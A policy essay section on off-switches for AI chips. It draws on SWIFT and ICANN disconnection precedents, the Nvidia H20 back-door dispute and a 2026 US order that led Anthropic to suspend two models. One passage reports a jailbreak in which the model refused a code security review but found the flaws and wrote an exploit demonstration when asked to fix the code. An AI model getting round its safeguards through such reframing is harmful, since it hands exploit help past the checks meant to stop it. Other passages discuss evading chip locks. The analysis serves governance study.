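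*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the most detailed design for an off-switch. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some circuitry that the chip cannot work without. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate for each block leaves little margin, because protection against tampering would need more space.

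Ansari's review cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop controls of this type, then another four years until they are widespread enough. If a major effort had started when the review came out, the lock would be in place between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic about development. They thought engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, though they also said most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research.

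These dates are a problem for anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Buterin's essay of November 2026 describes people who think AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If they are right, a lock built into new chips will come too late. Any delay it provides may also be short. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, and guesses that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

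No lock will keep out every attacker who has the chip in hand, and Ansari argues that it doesn't need to. Breaking the lock should cost companies and criminals more than complying, and a state that breaks it should leave evidence. A state laboratory could probably break the locks on a few chips, but breaking thousands one at a time would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

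Ansari compares this standard to the IAEA's, since the agency's seals are meant to show tampering more than to prevent it. The comparison is fair, but it shows a limit on what the lock can do against a powerful state. Once a state has broken its locks, the key-holder can only report the tampering, and the evidence is useful only if inspectors find it and other governments respond.

### Chips without the lock

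Cutting the world's computing power by 90% or 99% requires locks on at least that share of it. The unlocked remainder consists of older chips, undeclared chips, consumer hardware, and anything a country makes outside the scheme.

Older chips would keep the share of unlocked compute high for years. If every new AI chip had the lock from a certain day, the world's total computing power doubled each year, and nobody retired or modified an old chip, the locked share would reach 90% after about three years and four months, and 99% after more than six and a half years. Retiring old chips or fitting them with locks would shorten these times. Slower growth or a few factories making unlocked chips would lengthen them.

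Someone would also have to know where the old chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. These 4.5 million chips are 22% of the total, so if none of them came under a lock, they alone would be more than twice what a 90% cut allows. Finding where a chip is located is also harder than finding who owns it. The large data centres that Epoch had identified held only 15% of the chips.

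Koopmanschap and Barten expect any agreement to fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. As AI gets more efficient, these smaller sites will matter more. New chips are easier to track because so few factories can make or package them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones. Four included kill switches, and three included offline licensing.

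A state able to make its own AI chips could slowly leave the scheme by producing chips without the lock. Petrie and colleagues admit this about flexHEG, and it applies equally to Buterin's lock. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that developing and spreading the locks may take about as long as the present concentration of chipmaking lasts.

A pause does not strictly need a lock on the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which states gather their AI chips in monitored buildings and, as a last resort, the operator cuts the power to a whole site from a single point. This works on both old and new chips and requires no new technology. But the switch is in the host country, so an international body could use it only if that country's government cooperated or someone could force it to.

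## SWIFT and ICANN: two technical bodies able to disconnect a country

Nobody has yet had to run a lock on the world's AI chips, but two existing institutions have roughly the kind of power its operator would have. SWIFT carries the messages banks send each other to move money. ICANN coordinates the endings of internet names, such as .com and .ru. Both describe themselves as neutral. SWIFT has cut off banks in Iran, Russia and Belarus, each time within days or weeks of the decision, while ICANN refused in 2022 to act against Russia.

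### A messaging company under Belgian law

Banks set up SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, in 1973 to replace the telex. It is a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, according to SWIFT's account of its role in sanctions. About 2,400 shareholders, all financial institutions, elect its 25 directors. The central banks of the large Western economies and Japan oversee it, led by Belgium's. A wider forum, created in 2012, shares information about this oversight with other central banks, including those of Russia and China.

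SWIFT carries messages between banks but holds no money. If a bank in Tehran wants to pay a supplier's bank in Frankfurt, it sends a standard message over SWIFT, and the money moves through accounts that banks keep with one another. A disconnected bank can still send instructions by fax or e-mail, but this is slow and error-prone, and a foreign bank that fears sanctions may not answer.

SWIFT says that governments and legislators decide on sanctions, and that it has no authority to do so and only carries out their decisions.

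### Iran, 2012 and 2018

The first cut-off came during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. According to Mondaq's *EU Decision Leads to SWIFT Disconnect of Iranian Financial Institutions*, EU governments decided on 15 March 2012 to bar companies such as SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. The decision took effect two days later. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reports that about 30 banks were affected. American politicians had been pushing for this, and in February a US Senate committee had approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions.

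SWIFT's chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented" and said the EU had forced it. FDD (2012) welcomed it in a press release that described Iran as the first country ever thrown out of SWIFT. That description was slightly too broad, because Iranian banks that the EU had not sanctioned stayed connected.

The US Energy Information Administration estimated that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. But the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and the United States was threatening banks that handled payments for it, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to SWIFT. The rule for reconnecting the banks, at least, was clear. SWIFT reconnected many of them in January 2016, when the EU took them off its sanctions list under the nuclear deal.

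The second cut-off, in November 2018, fits SWIFT's description of itself much less well. The United States had left the nuclear deal, but the EU remained in it. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that the US government told SWIFT to comply with American sanctions or risk being sanctioned itself, while the EU had tried to forbid compliance through a "blocking statute". On 5 November, the day the American sanctions returned, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks' access to its messaging system. According to AFP's *US sanctions* (2018), SWIFT called the step "regrettable" but necessary for the stability of the financial system, and described itself as "a global and neutral service provider".

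SWIFT maintains that it cannot choose whose sanctions to follow and must obey EU law. No EU law required the suspension in 2018, and the blocking statute weighed against it. SWIFT attributes the suspension to "an assessment of the economic situation" and leaves it out of its list of disconnections made because of sanctions. Euromoney noted at the time that most observers thought SWIFT was complying with US wishes. They were probably right. If so, the United States, which had no formal authority over SWIFT, got its way by threatening it, even though the EU, which did have authority, wanted the opposite.

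### Russia from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU amended its existing sanctions regulation on Russia, and SWIFT disconnected the banks the EU named, seven in March and three more in June, including Sberbank, the country's largest. Belarusian banks followed under a separate regulation. The EU added more Russian banks in March and July 2025. In July it also widened the messaging ban on certain banks to cover all transactions with them. SWIFT again said that, as a company under Belgian law, it had to comply.

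The EU chose which Russian banks to disconnect from SWIFT with its own energy needs in mind. In 2022 it left Gazprombank connected, through which European customers paid for Russian gas. Sberbank, which also handled energy payments, stayed connected until June. Russia could therefore still receive payment for its most valuable exports.

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by less than 2%. High energy prices and the central bank's quick response helped. Western governments had also frozen about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, so the effect of the SWIFT ban is as hard to isolate as it was in Iran. Still, the figures show that losing SWIFT is not enough by itself to bring down a large economy, at least when the ban has gaps.

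### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used SWIFT as one of two main cases in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone wants to connect where others already have. A state can turn a hub against its rivals if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to use it. It can then watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT has been used for both. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace the financing of terrorism.

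The cut-offs of 2012 and 2022 match the theory closely, with the EU as the state that had jurisdiction. Whether the 2018 suspension also matches depends on what counts as "effective" jurisdiction. SWIFT's registered office was in Belgium, but its member banks needed dollars and access to American banks, which gave Washington leverage over it that Belgian law could not remove. A country that makes the chips or supplies most of the institution's budget might have similar leverage over an AI key-holder.

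Buterin's lock would be a chokepoint, but its key-holders could monitor little because operators could stay anonymous. Per-chip licences would create a chokepoint and also allow monitoring, because the provider would have to keep a record of which chips it had licensed.

### What others built instead

In September 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea, the European Parliament asked the EU to consider excluding Russia from SWIFT. The EU did not do so, but the Bank of Russia began building its own messaging network, SPFS, that year, eight years before Russia needed it. According to the Bank of Russia, SPFS had 557 users by early 2024, including 159 foreign users from 20 countries. SWIFT has 11,000, but SPFS lets banks exchange messages within Russia whatever the EU decides. In June 2024 the EU forbade European companies operating outside Russia to connect to SPFS, evidently to contain the network.

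China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, settles payments in yuan. It moves the money itself and often relies on SWIFT for the messages. The People's Bank of China reported that CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, 43% more than the year before. It had nearly 1,700 participants by then, though only about 170 connected directly. China also wanted to promote its currency, so sanctions explain only part of this growth.

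Euromoney reported that Iran was looking into alternatives, including a state-backed cryptocurrency, within weeks of the 2018 suspension. In 2023 Iran linked its domestic messaging network to Russia's. Britain, France and Germany set up a clearing house called INSTEX in 2019 so that companies could trade with Iran without sending money across borders. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

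INSTEX failed because companies feared American sanctions regardless of how payments were routed. A substitute for the hub is therefore of limited use while the hub's controller can punish those who use the substitute. But the Russian case suggests that the threat of a cut-off is enough to make a country start building a substitute, and that this reduces the damage if the cut-off comes years later. A country worried about an AI key-holder would have the same reason to stockpile or manufacture unlocked chips before the key-holder had refused a signature.

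### What ICANN controls

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company in California, founded in 1998. The domain name system translates the names people use into the numbers computers use to find each other. It does this in steps, as Judge Henderson explains in *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). To find google.com for the first time, a user's internet provider asks a root server where to find .com, and then asks .com's own servers where to find Google. The root servers all use one list, the root zone file. If an ending such as Iran's .ir disappears from that list, most people can no longer reach any site under it by name.

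ICANN does not edit this list alone. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, receives and checks change requests, and a separate "root zone maintainer" carries them out, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020). The maintainer is Verisign, an American company. Independent organisations run most of the root servers.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to revoke, permanently or temporarily, the three domain endings Russia uses (.ru, .рф and .su), to help revoke the security certificates of sites under them, and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He argued that this would hinder propaganda and lead people to reliable information elsewhere. He said he would separately ask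 RIPE NCC, which allocates numerical internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw those of its Russian members.

Marby refused two days later. His reply, quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, said that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative. It mostly checked requests from within the country concerned, and could not act on one country's request about another. Doing so, he said, would permanently damage trust in the system. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain* adds more practical grounds: other companies issue the certificates, other operators run the root servers, and citizens need broad internet access to get reliable information.

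Some of these grounds concern ICANN's power to act, and others concern whether it should. ICANN had no power over certificates and root servers, but its power over the domains is less clear. Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, correctly told ICANN's community that no single actor could control the internet or shut it down. But ICANN's affiliate and Verisign presumably had the technical means to take .ru off the list, if both had been willing to ignore the rules.

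RIPE NCC also refused, saying that wars and political disputes should not affect the means to communicate. The measure probably would not have done what Fedorov wanted anyway. A government can order internet providers in its territory to use its own copy of the root. If Russia had done this, Russians would have kept reading state media at .ru addresses, while readers abroad would have lost access to those sites and to the .ru sites of Russian hospitals, universities and opposition groups.

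### The creditors who wanted .ir

In June 2014, two years before American oversight of ICANN ended, victims of terrorist attacks and relatives of the dead tried to take Iran's domain through the courts. US courts had awarded them hundreds of millions of dollars against Iran, Syria and North Korea, which had not paid. Some had lost family members in the 1996 bus bombings on Jaffa Road in Jerusalem, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. They served legal papers on ICANN seeking all three countries' domains, so that they could sell or license the right to run them. There was a precedent for making money from a country's domain, since Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, had earned millions from a company that wanted to run .tv.

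A district court rejected the claim that November because it did not think a country's domain was property that creditors could seize under local law. The appeals court upheld the result in August 2016 on a different ground. It assumed, without deciding, that the domains were property in which the three states had some attachable interest. But American law lets a court protect third parties when creditors pursue a terrorist state's property, and the court held that seizing the domains would inevitably harm those parties.

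If the root had pointed to the creditors' servers, those servers would have lacked the records needed to locate individual .ir sites, because the records were on servers in Iran and Iran's operators were not going to hand them over. The larger danger was a "split root", in which other countries publish a rival list and tell their providers to follow it, so that the same name could lead to different places depending on where the user was. Nothing technical stops them from doing this. The US government had warned the court that a seizure might cause people around the world "to turn their backs on ICANN for good".

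ICANN therefore won partly because its power is fragile. Even the creditors had conceded that it held its position only because the rest of the world let it. But the ruling left open whether the United States should decide such cases at all. The American court accepted that it could hear a demand for another country's domain, and it refused the demand because of the consequences.

### The end of American stewardship

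At the time of that ruling, the US Department of Commerce still had to approve every change to who ran a country's domain. The US government called its part "largely symbolic", a check that ICANN had followed its own procedures. Other governments disagreed. *New book declaring independence in cyberspace* (Internet Governance Project, 2025) summarises an account by the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, in which American control set off repeated conflicts over state sovereignty. ICANN's early instability and weak accountability had given the United States a reason to keep control. But one government's veto over a system that everyone used was hard to defend, even if that government never abused it.

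ICANN negotiated new accountability rules between 2014 and 2016, and the American role ended in October 2016. Some Americans considered the change illegitimate. In a 2016 statement quoted by the internet industry site CircleID, Stephen Miller, then an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, said that American oversight had kept the internet free from censorship and that giving it up would hand influence to countries including China and Russia. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller thinks ICANN has since shown its neutrality, and he cites its refusal to remove Russian domains as evidence.

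But ICANN is still an American company and has to follow US sanctions rules when it collects money (CircleID, *Senate Letter to ICANN Board Showcases Critical Misunderstanding*, 2016). Congress could presumably pass a law ordering it to drop a domain, much as the EU ordered SWIFT to drop banks. The dispute over who should be in charge also continues. In November 2025, before a UN review of internet governance, some proposals called for taking the management of addresses away from ICANN (Barfield, *'Splinternets' threat to be avoided, says web address controller*, 2025). Kurtis Lindqvist, ICANN's head, expected them to fail and said even formerly sceptical countries believed the present model had worked.

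### Guarding the root key

ICANN also looks after the root key-signing key, and its custody of that key is the closest working model for how an AI key-holder's key could be kept. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has tampered with the answers it gets from the domain name system. The root key-signing key is at the top of the chain of signatures and signs a second key, which Verisign holds and uses to sign the root list, according to ICANN's *Inside the Room*.

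The root key is in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States, one near each coast. Staff and outside witnesses meet at one of them, typically four times a year, for a "ceremony" at which they sign Verisign's keys for a coming quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the main rules:

- Three of a site's seven "crypto officers" must use their credentials to activate the device. None may have ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign.
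- Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them can rebuild it.
- A signature may last at most 21 days and may not expire more than 180 days ahead.

All the officers' smartcards use the PIN 11223344, but the security comes from the guarded rooms, the separate safe deposit keys and the number of people watching. The first officers, chosen in 2010, came from countries including Benin, Brazil, Nepal and Russia, and one holder of a backup share was from China, according to IANA's *Launch TCR Selection*.

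Almost everything about a root key ceremony is on record. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) covers the ceremony of 11 February 2026 in El Segundo, California, and provides the script annotated with what took place, footage from three cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. The logs include signatures for going back to the old root key in case the new one caused trouble. The switch to the new key took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that it went to plan, though ICANN was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. An AI key-holder would need a similar fallback, because a botched change of key could stop chips by mistake.

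The arrangement also has a built-in expiry date, like Buterin's lock. If the ceremonies ended and the prepared signatures ran out, computers that check signatures would reject the root's answers in every country at once. The designers have tried to prevent this. Five officers at a site would have to stay away to block a ceremony there, and the other site has seven of its own. The policy also requires an emergency procedure for when too few officers can come, and allows staff to prepare signatures further ahead if they doubt that the next ceremony can take place. An AI lock, however, is sometimes meant to cause an interruption, so its designers could not copy these safeguards without giving somebody a way to override a refusal to sign.

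These safeguards protect the key from theft, forgery and secret use, but they don't prevent a bad decision about the list of domains. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the officers help activate the device, watch, and attest that the staff followed the procedure. They don't decide which domains stay on the list. The root key signs only other keys, so if ICANN and Verisign had agreed to remove .ru, Verisign could have signed the new list with its own key, without holding a ceremony or telling the officers.

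ICANN's ceremonies are good evidence that an institution can guard a key for more than fifteen years with outsiders present, but they don't show how those outsiders would behave under government pressure if each signature were a political choice, as it would be for an AI key-holder.

### Why one complied and the other refused

| | SWIFT and the sanctioned banks | ICANN and .ru |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The EU, by law, in 2012 and from 2022; the United States, by threat, in 2018 | Ukraine, by letter |
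| Power over the institution | Legal authority (EU); financial leverage (United States) | None |
| Stated mandate | Neutral service that obeys applicable law | Neutral coordinator with no power to impose sanctions |
| Smallest target | One bank | Every site under a country's ending |
| Cost to bystanders | Lost trade and blocked payments, which the EU limited by sparing some banks | Broken links for users everywhere, and perhaps a split root |

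Mandate explains the least about why SWIFT disconnected banks and ICANN refused to disconnect Russia. Both institutions professed neutrality in nearly the same words, but SWIFT still disconnected banks once a strong enough government insisted. ICANN has never had to refuse an order from a government that could enforce it. Its neutrality was genuine when it turned down Ukraine's request in 2022, but it was also easy to maintain, because Ukraine could not compel it and the United States did not try.

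Jurisdiction explains more, but it doesn't explain the .ir case, because American courts had authority over ICANN and the plaintiffs had valid judgments. The US government sided with ICANN because the remedy would have hurt too many others and might have wrecked the domain name system. With SWIFT, the EU could disconnect individual banks and leave gas payments alone, so it had much less reason to hold back.

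Two institutions are a small sample, but they suggest that a switch is more tempting to use when it can single out a target. Per-chip licences for AI would resemble SWIFT in this respect, while Buterin's identical signatures would resemble the DNS root, which nobody with power over ICANN has yet used to remove a country.

Identical signatures would not protect the institution from its host country. SWIFT and ICANN are private organisations, subject to the law of the place where they are registered. The IAEA has immunity from Austrian courts, and an AI key-holder could have a similar agreement with its host. Such immunity would help against a legislature like the EU's, or against creditors like those who tried to seize Iran's .ir domain. It would have done little for SWIFT in 2018, when the pressure came from the United States rather than from Belgium, where SWIFT is based.

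## Remote shutdown in practice, 2025-2026: Nvidia chips in China and a US order to Anthropic

No international body has controlled an off switch for AI chips, but two disputes show how governments and companies react when one country may be able to turn off AI in others. In July 2025, China told the American chip designer Nvidia to explain a suspected back door in a chip it sold there. In June 2026, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to turn off two of its models for all customers worldwide.

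### A suspected switch in the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese customers, limiting its performance to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that licences were coming. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over what it called back-door security risks in the H20. A back door is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device or control it.

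The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location and that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not cite any test of an H20.

China was right about the lawmakers. In May, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had told Reuters he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. A White House plan published eight days before the summons also recommended looking into location checks. China had good reason to think some people in Washington wanted a kill switch, but this was not evidence that the H20 contained one.

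Nvidia denied it the same day. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches or back doors. Reber argued that a control wired into a chip gives hackers and hostile states a permanent flaw to look for. He rejected the comparison with phones that can be erased remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature. The argument was convenient for a company that wanted to sell in both countries, but it is a serious one and applies equally to a kill switch that governments have openly agreed on.

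The regulator published no evidence of a back door at the time. Nvidia could not easily prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors had no hidden off-switch.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill that China was worried about, has still not passed. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

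Supporters of the Chip Security Act now hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November senators were considering whether to include the Act and two other chip bills. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December.

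The bill would make exporters of advanced chips verify where the chips are. The Commerce Department could choose from methods including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. The bill would not require an off-switch, but Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes that Commerce would also have to study further methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the committee's text provides for "periodic" inspections, and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

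Chipmakers and lawmakers disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Foster heard from Nvidia representatives that tracking is feasible, though never in writing. He was talking about tracking chips, not disabling them, but his account could still make Nvidia's public denials harder to believe in Beijing.

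### What China did about foreign chips

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The timing suggests the suspected back door was one reason. But the *Financial Times* reported that officials were also angry with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

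China's next steps look more like industrial policy. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials had concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as any the United States let Nvidia sell there. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only domestic AI chips.

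In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. China partly reversed course in late January 2026 and cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy the chip, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. Reuters explained the change as an attempt to balance China's need for computing power against support for its own chipmakers.

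Fear of an off-switch was probably not decisive, because China approved a better chip from the same American company while Congress was still working on the tracking bill. The fear may have mattered more for the government's own systems, since officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government work and the November rule applied to data centres with state money. But both facts could also be explained by a wish to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. American export controls also limited what China could buy, which gave it a reason to build its own chips whether or not the imported ones had a switch. Suspicion of a switch probably added to a policy that China already had.

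The dispute is weak evidence about how states would react to an international key-holder. China objected to a switch that a rival might control alone and in secret, whereas Buterin's lock would be public and under international control. But the H20 shows that suspicion of a switch can cause a dispute even if there is no switch. An agreed lock would not end such suspicion, because the same chip could contain a second, secret one. Before relying on such chips, a state would want to examine their design and perhaps watch them being made.

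### A letter to one company

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous requests.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The letter ordered the company to get a Commerce Department licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

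The letter left Americans free to use the models and did not tell Anthropic to turn them off. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its other models running.

Anthropic carried out this shutdown itself, not through a lock on the chips. It stopped offering two models, but the processors that had run them still worked and could run something else. The models also still existed, so Anthropic could restore them a day after it had permission. The government could not turn the models off itself. It could only punish a company within its jurisdiction, and that power was enough to make the models unavailable worldwide within hours.

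The order targeted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not apply it selectively, so it affected everyone, as Buterin's lock would. Even when an order targets particular users, whether the shutdown is selective can depend on what the operators know about their users.

### The reason for the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. On the day it arrived, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government had described the evidence only verbally.

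The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws, but when the researchers asked it to fix the code, it found several flaws. In one case it also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other models could also find.

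The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. The company tested eight other models, including one of its own smallest and two from OpenAI, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading. CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity.

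Accounts differ on whether the government first gave Anthropic a fair chance to act. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. CEPA writes that Anthropic disputes this and says it got a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

### The law behind it

Lutnick relied on export control law. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions in the letter. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

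Commerce had regularly sent such "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect without public rule-making, and the government does not publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), this type of letter was familiar, but its breadth was unprecedented. The provision on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

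Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

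Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign company can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay disputes this reply by pointing to the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That rule excludes the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, recover the original code from it.

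Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's answers if they help an attacker. But the letter imposed the licence requirement on the models, not on particular answers.

Christakis convincingly explains the awkward fit. If the administration wanted the models offline for everybody, no law clearly allowed it to order that. No agency can recall an AI model the way regulators can recall a drug. The main emergency powers law requires a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mostly for directing production. Export control was the quickest tool available, and it applies to foreigners.

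### How anyone could contest it

The letter explained how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic would have had to apply to the department that had imposed the restriction. On 18 June, six days after the order, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. In that letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether it had held other models to the same standard, what criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide.

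One customer, the Californian legal software company Legion LegalTech, had developers in Canada who could no longer do their work. It sued the US government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not later regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

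Negotiation was faster. Anthropic's engineers and executives met officials repeatedly, and on 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". He could change the list or bring back the licence requirement at any time, according to The State of AI. On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

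Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which of these changes had satisfied officials. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore not know how to get the order lifted.

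The administration could also restrict a model without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved the partners. Because the limit was formally voluntary, OpenAI's customers had no order to challenge.

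### Allies and customers

Some of America's closest partners lost access along with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early in June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took it away within days. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but lost access to the models in the middle of its evaluation. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that one source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

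Many politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left were alarmed. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who said that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be at fault if it did not now diversify. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines. The reaction resembles Russia's decision to start building a substitute for SWIFT after the first threats, except that these countries were US allies and the order did not target them specifically.

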